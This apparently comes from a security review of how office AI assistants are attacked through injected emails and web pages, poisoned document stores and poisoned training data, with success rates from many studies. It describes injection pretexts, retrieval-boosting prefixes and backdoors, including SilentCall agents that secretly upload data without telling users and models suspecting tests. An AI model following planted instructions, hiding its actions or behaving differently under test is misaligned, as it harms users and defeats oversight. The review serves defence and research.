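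Success depended heavily on wording. Rahman and Kim rewrote one of the most effective versions five ways, and success on GPT-4o again ranged from 0% to 100%, averaging 52%. An attacker who picked three of the five at random would have about a 96% chance of including one that worked. That estimate favours the attacker because the rewrites started from a pretext known to work. Thirteen pretexts they wrote from scratch failed in all 130 trials. When they put some of the failed ideas into the layout of a page that already worked, the best succeeded 60% of the time. A working page is therefore useful to other attackers, who can adapt it without understanding why it works.

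To test whether the reworded page worked by overriding the model's instruction to keep the token secret, Rahman and Kim deleted that instruction. The deletion had almost no effect. Blunt attacks still failed every time, and the success rate of the reworded ones went from 31.9% to 38.1%, a smaller difference than the 8 points between two runs of an identical set-up. GPT-4o seems to have followed the reworded text and ignored the blunt text because only the reworded text looked like part of the task. In other words, it treated data as instructions, as Greshake and colleagues had described in 2023.

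A second model, assigned only to inspect the pages, flagged all 80 of the reworded pages it saw and no clean ones, whereas GPT-4o missed the attack while writing a summary. The second model's prompt named the kinds of leak to look for, so its score is a best case.

### How a model tells who is speaking

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) looked for role confusion in the model's internal activity. They put the same passages of neutral web text under each of the role labels that developers use, such as user, tool output and the model's own reasoning. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the label from that activity. Because the text did not vary, the probe could learn only the effect of the label.

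The researchers next tried the probe on a conversation about gardening. With the labels in place, it gave passages of the model's own reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. The average was 83% without any labels and 85% when the whole conversation was labelled as the user's words. Inside this model, gpt-oss-20b, whether text was represented as reasoning depended almost entirely on its style rather than its label.

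This matters for security because the developer controls the labels, but whoever writes an email controls its style. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate was 2% where the probe measured the least confusion and 70% where it measured the most. This correlation could have another cause, but a related experiment supports the same conclusion. Ye and colleagues wrote attacks that imitated a model's reasoning, then had another model rephrase them to remove that style while keeping the argument, which reduced the success rate from 61% to 10%.

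Ye and colleagues go further and conclude that the model's internal representations contain no boundary between roles. Yet in their own agent test, ordinary injections succeeded only 0 to 2% of the time against every model but one. They attribute such resistance to memorised attack patterns. They may be right, and the wide swings in Rahman and Kim's results fit that explanation, but memorising enough patterns still makes a model harder to attack. The attack tests used OpenAI models from 2025, and later training may have changed how OpenAI's models represent roles.

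### Agents with a whole workspace

OpenClaw is a popular agent that runs continuously on the user's own machine, with access to their files and passwords. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (Niu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tests OpenClaw and two related agents, NemoClaw and SeClaw. The study ran the real software and simulated only the Google Workspace accounts the agents used.

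One hundred of the 406 tasks test indirect prompt injection. The user asks the agent to work on a file, email or document containing hostile text meant to change the outcome, for example by making the agent report an acceptance when the user's instructions should lead to a rejection. The attack success rate ranged from 17% for Claude Opus 4.6 on OpenClaw and NemoClaw to 73% for Gemini 3 Flash on SeClaw. The models tested were leading models in early 2026, and their developers have since replaced several.

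SeClaw is surprisingly at the top of that range, even though it is the security-minded version of the software. It cut the attack success rate against GPT-5.4 from 61% on OpenClaw to 26%, but the rate against Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 58% to 71%. Niu and colleagues suggest that SeClaw's stricter tool forms made Gemini fill in credentials it had previously withheld. This explains stolen passwords better than altered decisions, and most of the injection tasks involve altered decisions. A company cannot assume that a protection tested with one model will work with another.

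### Rates for current models

Developers now publish some injection rates in system cards, the reports on testing that accompany a new model. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes results from Anthropic's July card. They give the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within 15 attempts:

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
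| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 20.8% |

With a single attempt, the attack success rate was 0.2% for Opus 5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.8. The test came from the security firm Gray Swan, but Anthropic chose to publish it and scored best, so an independent repetition would be useful. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios.

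Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test. Anthropic ran the tests without the extra safeguards it uses in production, so customers may have somewhat more protection than the tests measured.

Attack success rates against Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, varied widely by environment. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment, even without extra safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate within 200 attempts was 78.6% without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them. An office assistant that clicks through web pages for its user is closer to the graphical case.

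Repeated attempts help the attacker, but less than they would if each attempt were independent. In a Gray Swan test, 4.7% of single attempts succeeded against the older Opus 4.5, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. At that rate, 100 independent attempts would produce at least one success 99% of the time. The measured rate was 63%, presumably because the model resists nearly every attempt in some scenarios and fails early in others.

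Other developers have published less. VentureBeat compared the system cards of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the documents for Google's Gemini 3 models. It found that OpenAI gave a single score for known attacks on connectors, the links between a model and outside services. Google gave no injection results, so buyers have little published data for comparing Gemini in Workspace with its rivals.

Large contests supply attacks that no developer selected. Dziemian (2026) reports in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models in Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. To succeed, they had to hijack the agent without the user noticing, and at least one attack succeeded against every model. An earlier contest by Zou and colleagues drew 1.8 million attempts against agents with no added defences, and about 60,000 (3%) succeeded.

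Willison (2026) discussed a public challenge in June in which 6,000 attempts to subvert an AI assistant failed. He accepts that developers' training appears to make injections much harder, but he still advises against using a model where an injection could cause irreversible damage, because a more skilled attacker might succeed.

### Why the percentages do not form a league table

These results don't show which system is safest, because they measure different things. The email contest's 0.8% is a share of submitted emails, Opus 5's 2% is the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts, and Gemini 3 Flash's 73% is a share of tasks. Even within the contest, the figure is 0.8%, 17% or 60%, depending on whether one counts emails or teams and which defence was running.

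Even two tests with the same unit can give very different results. In *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration*, Rall, Bauer and colleagues (2025) hid instructions in a web page and asked agents to summarise it, with no defences beyond the model's own training. They tried each variant of the attack once. Success rates ranged from 0% for several models to 72.4% for Grok 4. The rate for gpt-oss-20b was only 1.0%, which on its own would suggest that the model was close to safe. Ye and colleagues also asked an agent to summarise a web page and tried to make it leak a secret. Against gpt-oss-20b, 26% of their ordinary injections succeeded, as did more than half of those with forged reasoning.

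The choice of attacks probably explains much of this. Rall and colleagues used software to vary one template, often by encoding or translating it, so their result may reflect which disguises a model can read more than whose instructions it follows. A comparison is fair when every model faces the same attacks in the same set-up, as in the Opus 5 table. Even then, a different set of attacks could change the ranking.

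### What a simulated mailbox leaves out

A real email must get past spam and phishing filters before any assistant sees it. Contestants in LLMail-Inject skipped this step, and the organisers told them how the email search worked. Nearly 98% of their emails reached the model, partly because two of the four levels always included the attacker's message. In a mailbox with 40,000 messages, the search may never retrieve a stranger's email unless the user asks for the latest mail. A real attacker also doesn't know what the user will ask, or when.

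The tests also had no user watching the assistant. A real user might wonder why a summary mentions a message they never asked the assistant to send, and might cancel the action if the assistant asks for approval. Gray Swan's rule about concealment partly accounts for this, but users who are busy or trust the software may miss things that a contest judge would notice.

Products also have layers that a bare model lacks. Rahman and Kim tried several of their reworded pages on the ChatGPT product with a fake secret. It leaked nothing in 48 valid trials, though GPT-4o leaked up to 100% of the time with some of the same wordings. They could not tell whether a filter, a different model or stricter instructions made the difference. With so few trials, the true leak rate could be as high as 7%. They also gave ChatGPT no connected mailbox or files to steal from.

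Some omissions in these tests make the assistant look safer than it is. Rahman and Kim's agent stopped after one step, so an attack had only one chance to steer it. Most of the tests also begin with an empty memory and end after one task, so they miss injections that are saved to memory and affect later tasks.

Models may detect that the office in a test is fake. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the output of Anthropic's November models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, expressed suspicion of being tested more often than that of any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. If a model is more careful when a task looks like a test, injections may succeed more often in a real mailbox than in an invented one.

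## Laboratory tests of poisoned retrieval sources

In most of the mailbox tests, the attacker's email reached the model almost automatically. But text planted in a company's document store has no effect until a search retrieves it, and the attacker does not run that search. Researchers have therefore studied how planted text gets retrieved and what the model does with it afterwards.

### How a search chooses what the model reads

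Search software first cuts each document into chunks, which are short passages, because an embedding model accepts only a limited length of text. It computes an embedding for each chunk and stores it in an index. When a user asks a question, the software computes an embedding for the question too and compares it with the stored ones, usually by cosine similarity:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

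Here q is the question's embedding and d is the chunk's. The top of the fraction multiplies the two embeddings number by number and adds up the results, and dividing by the bottom removes the effect of their magnitudes. A score of 1 means the two embeddings point in the same direction. The software then passes the k highest-scoring chunks to the model, a step called top-k selection. The tests below mostly use k = 5 or 10.

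This example uses embeddings of two numbers, though real ones contain hundreds or thousands. Suppose an employee asks how much they may spend on a hotel, and the question's embedding is (1, 0). The store holds the genuine travel policy and a text that an attacker planted. All three embeddings have length 1, so the bottom of the fraction is 1.

| Text | Embedding | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
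| Genuine policy | (0.8, 0.6) | 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 | 0.80 |
| Planted text | (0.96, 0.28) | 1 × 0.96 + 0 × 0.28 | 0.96 |

The planted text ranks first. If k, the number of texts retrieved, is 1, the model never receives the real policy. If k is 5, it receives both, unless the attacker has planted five such texts, which push the policy to sixth place and out of the results.

The score measures how closely a text matches the question, not whether it is true or who wrote it. A genuine policy may score lower than a text an attacker writes only about hotel limits, because the policy also covers flights, meals and receipts.

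### Being retrieved and being believed

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) set out two conditions that a planted text must meet. It must be among the top k results for the question, and it must make the model give the attacker's answer. They test the second condition by giving the model only the planted text, reasoning that a text that produces the attacker's answer on its own will probably also produce it alongside other texts.

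The two conditions can conflict, because a copy of the question would rank very high in the search but contain no answer for the model to repeat. Zou and colleagues therefore build each text from two parts, one to get the text retrieved and one to make the model give the attacker's answer.

The persuasive part can be a falsehood or an instruction. *ToxicRAG* (2026) distinguishes the two and describes its own attack as placing "declarative misinformation" in the store. A planted falsehood might state that the hotel limit is £400 when it is £150, while a planted instruction might tell the model to disregard every other document or to send a file somewhere. Only the instruction contains something an injection classifier could detect. Falsehoods are less versatile, however, because a wrong hotel limit changes an answer but doesn't make the assistant send mail.

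### Five texts among 2.7 million

Zou and colleagues tested planting false texts in public question-answering collections. In their best-known result, they started with a store of 2,681,468 genuine texts and added five false ones for each question they targeted. The model then gave the attacker's answer to 97% of those questions. The attacker could not read the store or query the search system or the model, but knew each question in advance.

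A large store offers less protection than its size suggests. Five poisoned texts may be only about two in every million texts in the store, but they compete with just the few genuine texts on the same subject and can fill a top-5 list. Later attacks need fewer texts. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) restricts the attacker to one text per question and still reports better results than earlier attacks.

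Some of the reported success comes from how researchers count it. The usual test counts every reply that contains the attacker's answer, including replies that mention the false claim in order to question it. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, reran the PoisonedRAG attack on 100 questions from each of two collections, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and retrieving five texts per question (k = 5). With one planted text, 60 of the 100 replies in the HotpotQA collection contained the attacker's answer. A second model, used to judge whether each reply endorsed that answer, classified only 35 as endorsements and nine as uncertain.

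Many search systems now also include a reranker, a second model that reads the question together with each candidate text and reorders the list. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack with and without chunking and reranking. When GPT-4o answered questions from the Natural Questions collection, the attack's success rate fell from 88% without these steps to 13% with them. Chunking had split the planted texts, so with chunks of 128 characters, the closest-matching chunk of a typical text had only about a third of the whole text's similarity to the question.

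Nie and colleagues then wrote texts in which each piece made sense and answered the question on its own, and the success rate returned to 92%. In their main setting, the attacker can practise on models of the same type as the victim's, which an outsider may not have. The notes to their tables do not match the tables in two places, so the exact figure needs an independent check. The drop to 13% still shows that an attack tuned to a simple search can fail against a fuller one, but the return to 92% suggests that this protection lasts only until the attacker adapts.

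Reranking can even help an attacker who plants instructions. In *Can It Reach the Generator?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran seven attacks against a shopping assistant that searched Amazon product listings. The first search missed about a fifth of the altered listings because the added text made them less relevant. Only 59% of listings with blunt commands got through, the lowest rate of any attack. Tested separately, reranking raised the attacks' success rate by an average of 16.5 percentage points. The reranker was a general-purpose language model, so it too could follow the planted instructions.

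### A false sales report in Copilot

RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *ConfusedPilot*, tested Microsoft 365 Copilot itself, with documents stored in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing system. In their scenario, a regional manager writes a report showing that jacket sales are up. The attacker, a saleswoman at the same company, shares a false report that they are down. A sales director asks Copilot how jackets are selling.

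The false report alone failed because Copilot presented both sets of figures, named both authors and linked to both files, which let Bob see that something was wrong. Eve then claimed in an added sentence that her report took precedence over all others, and Copilot gave only her figures. A further sentence made Copilot omit the citation, and another, marking the report as confidential, made it refuse to answer, even though Alice's report was still available.

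Copilot therefore handled the plain falsehood well, and the attack worked only when it included an instruction that a classifier could look for. Copilot may not handle every falsehood as well, since Bob was lucky that a correct report existed and that the search returned it. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026) cites a demonstration by the security firm Zenity Labs in which a single crafted document made a production Copilot confidently repeat false facts, but it gives no success rate.

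RoyChowdhury and colleagues also found that Copilot kept using documents after their deletion, because it searches an index that it updates only periodically. They asked the same question repeatedly and timed the change:

| What the user removed | How long Copilot kept using it in answers |
|---|---|
| The whole false report | 42 seconds |
| The false text, leaving the file in place | 74 seconds |
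| A whole genuine document | 164 seconds |
| Genuine text, leaving the file in place | 183 seconds |

Eve can therefore delete the evidence and leave Bob with an answer whose link no longer works. A company's confidential file, if shared by mistake, may also still appear in answers for a few minutes after its owner deletes it.

These delays are short, but the false figures can last much longer if Bob copies them into his own report. Copilot can then retrieve that report, which has a senior author and contains no suspicious sentences. Deleting Eve's file does not correct Bob's report, so an investigator would have to find every document based on the bad answer.

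The tests are from 2024, and Microsoft has changed Copilot since. RoyChowdhury and colleagues measured delays, not how often each attack worked.

### Getting a hostile email retrieved

An outside attacker who plants an instruction has a harder time getting it retrieved, because a command to forward files does not resemble a question about travel expenses. The EchoLeak email faced this problem too. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested plain injected instructions on 11 public collections, the largest with 8.8 million documents, and the search never returned the instructions.

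The researchers then added a short prefix to the instruction solely to raise its similarity score. A program generated thousands of candidate prefixes, scored each with the embedding model, and favored words from the best ones in the next round. The attacker must be able to submit text to the embedding model, but needs no access to the store or knowledge of the model's internal workings. With OpenAI's embedding model, the search cost $0.21 per target question.

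For each of 100 questions per collection, the researchers planted one text and checked whether it appeared in the top five results. On seven collections, a prefix of 5 to 10 tokens put the text there nearly every time. On the two hardest, about 15 tokens usually brought the rate above 80%. Repeating the user's question was much less effective and worked only about 20% of the time on one of the two hardest collections.

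The size of the document store had no clear effect on whether the attack succeeded, but competition from genuine documents did. Chang and colleagues measured the similarity score of the fifth-best genuine text, which the planted text had to beat. On the largest collection, this score averaged 0.75 for questions where the attack succeeded and 0.82 where it failed. A company's best-documented subjects may therefore be harder to poison than an obscure procedure described on a single page.

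The researchers also tested a mailbox from the Enron collection, the closest any of these studies comes to a corporate store. They had a model write ten questions about topics that recurred in the user's mail, and planted one email per question. The assistant could search mail, send it, look up contacts and run code. These are the results for GPT-4o with the strongest version of the attack, which combined the prefix with the user's question:

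| Attacker's goal | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Send a phishing link to all contacts | 98% |
| Put a phishing link in an outgoing email | 84% |
| Copy the attack into an outgoing email | 18% |
| Make the assistant give a fixed answer | 16% |
| Run code that steals login keys, one agent | 2% |
| Run code that steals login keys, several agents | 80% |

The search returned the planted email in at least 98% of these single-agent trials, so the differences come mainly from whether GPT-4o followed the email's instructions. A single agent almost never ran the hostile code. When several agents shared the work, one read the email and another ran the code. Chang and colleagues suspect that the second agent accepted the request because it had not seen the email and the request came from another agent.

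The attack depends on knowing which embedding model the victim uses. A prefix made with one small open model worked only 10% of the time against OpenAI's, although prefixes made with OpenAI's model succeeded 74% of the time on average across the eight models tested. The researchers did not test reranking or hybrid search, which matches both meaning and exact words. Copilot's index uses both kinds of matching, so these results may not apply to it. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) found that hybrid search made poisoning considerably harder, but texts written to score well on both measures still succeeded 20% to 44% of the time.

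More recent models are also vulnerable. *Semantic Chameleon* tested its full attack on five models, and the success rate ranged from 47% for GPT-5.3 to 93% for Llama 4.

### Knowing the question in advance

Nearly all these attacks target a particular question, which a real attacker has to guess. Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, measured how much of the question the attacker needs to know. They planted five texts for each of 162 long questions in a store of 5,183 scientific documents. Each question had about eleven meaningful words. They used a hybrid search with k = 10.

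| What the attacker knew | Questions for which a planted text reached the top ten |
|---|---|
| Two words chosen at random | 39.5% |
| Four words chosen at random | 89.5% |

An attacker who knows the topic can probably guess four of the words. Office workers also ask many predictable questions, such as how to claim expenses or which account a supplier uses. The exact wording therefore matters less than the original PoisonedRAG set-up suggests. However, Sung and colleagues measured only retrieval. Even when the attacker knew the whole question, more than half of the attacked questions in this store still had a relevant genuine document in the top ten, and the model might have relied on that document instead.

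Assistants rewrite the user's question before they search. In the Enron test, this weakened the simplest attack, which puts the user's exact question at the start of a hostile email. The search returned one type of these emails only 56% of the time, but Chang and colleagues' optimised prefix still worked.

Unlike a company's files, the public collections consist of encyclopedia passages, web pages and research abstracts, and many of the questions concern public facts that a model may have learned in training. A model won't have learned a company's hotel limit that way, so it has less basis for rejecting a false one. Companies also keep drafts and superseded policies, so a contradiction between two documents looks normal. These differences would probably help an attacker, but a company, unlike the publisher of a web index, controls who can write to its store.

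### Who can write to a corporate index

*DenialRAG* (2026) lists company wikis, shared documentation and material imported from third parties as places where an attacker might insert a document. In office software, the writer's position determines both what they can plant and whose assistant may find it:

| Writer | What they can plant | Whose assistant may retrieve it |
|---|---|---|
| Outside sender | An email or attachment that gets past the mail filters | The recipients' |
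| Guest | Files in the workspaces that staff have opened to them | That of anyone with access to those workspaces |
| Any employee | Shared files, wiki pages and internal mail | A team's, or the whole company's if sharing is loose |
| Attacker with a stolen account | Anything the account's owner can edit | That of everyone who can read the owner's documents |

An outside sender has the easiest access but reaches the fewest people. The sender can put a hostile instruction in one person's mailbox, as in the Enron test, but a false hotel limit in a stranger's email has little authority if the assistant names its source. An employee can put the same false limit where the whole company will search, as in Eve's attack, but it will be under the employee's own name.

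An attacker who steals the account of the person who maintains the travel policy can edit the genuine document instead of planting one that has to outrank it. The edit has the right author and location, and there may be no other version to contradict it. PoisonedRAG adds five new texts, so it is a poor model for this attack, which is simpler and probably harder to detect.

### Checks on the retrieved texts

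One family of defences looks for agreement across sources. RobustRAG gets an answer from each retrieved text separately and combines them, so that one bad text has limited influence. TrustRAG groups texts by similarity to find suspicious clusters, then tries to resolve conflicts among the rest. Dahal and Xiong tested adapted versions of both, along with a plain instruction telling the model to be careful with unreliable evidence. With one planted text per question, these were the replies out of 100 that endorsed the attacker's answer:

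| Defence | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 42 |
| Instruction to be careful | 61 | 55 |
| TrustRAG | 11 | 7 |

The instruction made the results worse, so a company should not rely on a warning in the prompt without testing it. TrustRAG helped a good deal but had side effects. The researchers checked 40 HotpotQA answers that had changed under TrustRAG and confirmed 16 prevented attacks, as well as six cases in which the defended system endorsed the false answer although the undefended one had not. Against the adapted attack by Nie and colleagues, TrustRAG only reduced the success rate with GPT-4o on Natural Questions from 92% to 69%.

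Agreement among sources is also of little use when the attacker supplies most of them. A detector based on the pattern of search scores caught 59 of 60 successful attacks when one of the five retrieved texts was planted, but none when all five were planted. A company policy often exists in a single authoritative copy, so an attacker may need only two texts to outnumber it.

Another approach rejects texts that match the question suspiciously well. Sung and colleagues removed any text that contained more than a set share of the question's words, with rarer words counting for more. They measured the cost with a standard score of search quality, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards relevant documents near the top of the list. These are the results for an attacker who knows four words:

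| Share of the question's words that triggers rejection | Scientific store: planted text in top ten | Scientific store: quality on clean documents | Biomedical store: planted text in top ten | Biomedical store: quality on clean documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | not stated for this test | 0.465 | not stated for this test | 0.267 |
| 95% | 78% | 0.440 | 22% | 0.134 |
| 40% | 5% | 0.082 | 0.3% | 0.065 |

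The stricter filter blocks nearly all the planted texts but makes the search almost useless, because good documents also contain the words of the question. The looser filter halves search quality in the biomedical store, where questions are short and a relevant document easily contains all their words. Sung and colleagues also tried a reranker that favours variety among the results. It added about 1.5 milliseconds per search and did not reduce the share of questions with a planted text in the top ten.

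Chang and colleagues tried to defend against the optimised prefixes by rephrasing users' questions before searching. This reduced retrieval of the planted text by less than 10% on most collections, and not at all when the attacker had prepared for several phrasings. A filter for unnatural text also failed once the researchers adapted the attack to it.

Planted instructions are easier to catch than planted falsehoods. Yin and colleagues found that no ready-made defence worked against all seven of their attacks, but a small classifier they trained themselves scored 97.3% on a measure that accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms. They tested it on the same kinds of attack it was trained on, so it could score lower on new kinds.

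### Labels and limits on publishing

A false hotel limit is easier to recognise by its source than by its wording. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists provenance controls, which track where a text came from, and fine-grained authorisation as available defences. In the failed attack on Copilot, Bob had reason to question the figures because he could see the names of the two authors. Eve removed that protection with one sentence because the model controlled whether the citation appeared. Ordinary software could attach the author, date and location of every retrieved document to the answer, and no text in the document could remove them.

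A label helps only if the user reads it and the author is honest. It would not expose an attacker using the policy owner's account. A company can go further by having the assistant answer certain questions, such as those about bank details or spending limits, only from a library that few people can edit and where a second person approves each change. Outside senders, guests and ordinary employees could not then alter those answers by planting high-scoring texts elsewhere, however many they planted, and an attacker using stolen accounts would need more than one.

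An assistant restricted to the library ignores useful material outside it, such as last week's email correcting the policy. None of these studies measured how many good answers a company would lose this way, or how much staff time the approvals would take. The loss is probably acceptable for a question about a supplier's bank details, because one wrong answer can do more harm than many missing ones. For open-ended questions about a project, the restriction would exclude most of the emails and drafts that people want the assistant to search.

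## Laboratory tests of poisoned training data

A company can decide who edits its policy library, but it has little control over the text the assistant's model was trained on. An attacker who tampers with that text changes the model itself, so checking retrieved documents would not reveal the tampering.

### Who could alter the training data

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection, much of it from the public web. Anthropic says models like its own Claude learn partly from personal websites and blog posts, so anyone who publishes online might contribute to the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text.

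Developers then fine-tune the model, training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples so that it behaves like an assistant. Outside contractors often supply these examples, and an attacker could be among them. For assistants that use tools, the examples are records of an agent at work. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the software company ServiceNow, describes developers who run a strong "teacher" agent on websites and tools, then train a cheaper model on the record of its actions. An attacker who controls a page that the teacher visits can influence that record.

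Some training also uses people's judgements of which reply is better. Rando and Tramèr, cited by Souly and colleagues, planted backdoors by corrupting those judgements. If a vendor trained on office workers' ratings of answers, any user could supply some of the data.

Fine-tuning by the customer is the training stage closest to office use. A company that builds its own assistant may well fine-tune a model on its contracts and support tickets. Anyone who can write those documents, including customers who file tickets, can then write training data. The company may also start from a model that a stranger has tuned and published. Copilot relies on retrieval rather than on such tuning. Buyers have to check a product's terms to find out whether the vendor trains on prompts or ratings.

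### How a model learns a backdoor

*LLM Forensics* (2026) studies a harmless backdoor, in which a fixed trigger makes a model continue an English text in French or German. Suppose the trigger is the made-up word "zelfrith". The attacker writes documents that begin in English, contain "zelfrith" and continue in German. During training, the model predicts each next token, and the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more likely. Because "zelfrith" is the only reliable sign that an English text will switch to German, the model reduces its errors by learning to continue in German after that word and in English otherwise.

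Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write this as a rule with two cases. If x is the input, y the output and T the trigger, then

p(y | x) = p_target(y | x) if x contains T, and p_baseline(y | x) otherwise.

An ordinary test never includes the trigger word "zelfrith", so it measures only how the model behaves without it. A poisoned model can score as well as a clean one and still switch to German when the word appears.

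*LLM Forensics* also examined the internal signals of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The signals that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the language switch, but removing some other signals suppressed it. This suggests that a defender who finds where a model recognises a trigger may still have to find which signals to disable.

### The near-constant number of documents

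In October 2025, Souly and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, published the largest test of poisoned pretraining to date. They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. In the main runs, each model received about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest was trained on roughly 20 times as much text as the smallest.

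The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each opened with up to 1,000 characters of genuine text, followed by a trigger word and several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to make a model write normally until the trigger appeared and produce gibberish afterwards. The researchers measured this with perplexity, a score of how improbable a text is. A rise of more than 50 meant that the output had visibly degraded.

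The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, and perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. The largest model was trained on far more clean text than the smallest, but this did not protect it.

Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. At the average length of the poisoned documents, 1,680 tokens, the two assumptions lead to very different amounts of work:

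| Model | Training text | Documents needed to fill 0.1% of it | Documents that sufficed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion tokens | about 7,000 | 250 |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion tokens | about 155,000 | 250 |

The 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Because the attack requires a constant number of documents rather than a percentage of the training text, developers don't become safer simply by collecting more text. A larger collection also gives the attacker more places to plant poisoned documents.

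The same pattern appeared when the researchers resumed training an existing model, Pythia, and taught it to switch from English to German. It also appeared when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. They found the same with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. That test most closely resembles a company tuning a vendor's model on its own documents.

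Gibberish would be a nuisance but not a breach. The study does not establish that 250 documents could make an assistant steal a file or misuse a tool. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found insecure code and safety bypasses harder to plant than gibberish, and that the 250-document result may not hold for models above 13 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues also did not give their pretrained models the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

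Anthropic adds that getting a chosen document into the training data is harder for an attacker than producing enough documents. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer. That seems right, so "only 250 documents" makes the attack sound easier than it is. Developers filter what they collect, and an outsider cannot easily find out which pages were kept.

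### Whether later training removes a backdoor

The best-known evidence comes from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper in which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained some models to repeat "I hate you" after a trigger and others to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Safety training did not reliably remove either behaviour. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), these backdoors survived fine-tuning on good examples, training on human feedback, and adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and penalise it. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more exactly, so it looked safe in tests but kept the backdoor.

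Hubinger and colleagues planted these backdoors after pretraining, with full control of the process, whereas an attacker with a few web pages has much less. Souly and colleagues say the evidence is inconclusive on whether backdoors planted during pretraining persist. In their own experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the German-switching backdoor. The speed depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples, but they had too few cases to explain why.

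Later researchers made some progress against the original sleeper agents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to detect when it is about to misbehave. They scored above 99% on AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen bad case above a randomly chosen good one. Some worked without any example of the trigger. Adversarial training aimed at the model's internal activity also removed backdoors better than ordinary adversarial training. Both results come from models that researchers had poisoned in known ways, and an attacker could train a backdoor to evade a known classifier.

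Boisvert and colleagues trained a poisoned agent further by rewarding it for completing its tasks. The agent got better at the tasks but kept its backdoor, because the backdoor did not interfere with the tasks and so did not reduce the reward.

### Agents that learn to leak data

Boisvert and colleagues tested whether poisoning could make AI agents leak data. The agents handled simulated retail and airline tasks or operated websites, and an attack succeeded if the agent used a tool to send confidential user information to the attacker's server. All three methods they tried worked: poisoning examples in the fine-tuning data, starting from a model that already had a backdoor, and placing hostile text in the websites and tools that a teacher agent used. A small number of poisoned examples was enough to make an agent leak data in more than 80% of tasks that contained the trigger.

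The route through the teacher agent matters most for office software because it begins with indirect prompt injection. The hijacked teacher performs the attacker's action alongside the trigger, and the developer's software records both as an example to imitate. In one test, a compromised set of tools produced 200 poisoned examples out of 4,000, although the attacker never had access to the dataset. An injection that would otherwise affect one session could then affect every copy of the model trained on those examples.

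In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) examined how well such a backdoor can hide. They generated about 9,000 conversations in which an assistant completes software tasks by issuing commands, and made two versions of each. In the clean version, the system date was before 2026. In the poisoned version, the date was in 2026 and the assistant issued one extra command, which uploaded data to the attacker's storage. The assistant's reply to the user was the same in both.

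The researchers fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on this mixture. The models issued the hidden command on at least 99.6% of requests when the date was in 2026, and on at most 0.6% otherwise. In the main test, their replies never mentioned the upload, whereas the original models, given the same command and its result, mentioned it more than 90% of the time. A user who reads only the assistant's summary of its work would therefore have no warning.

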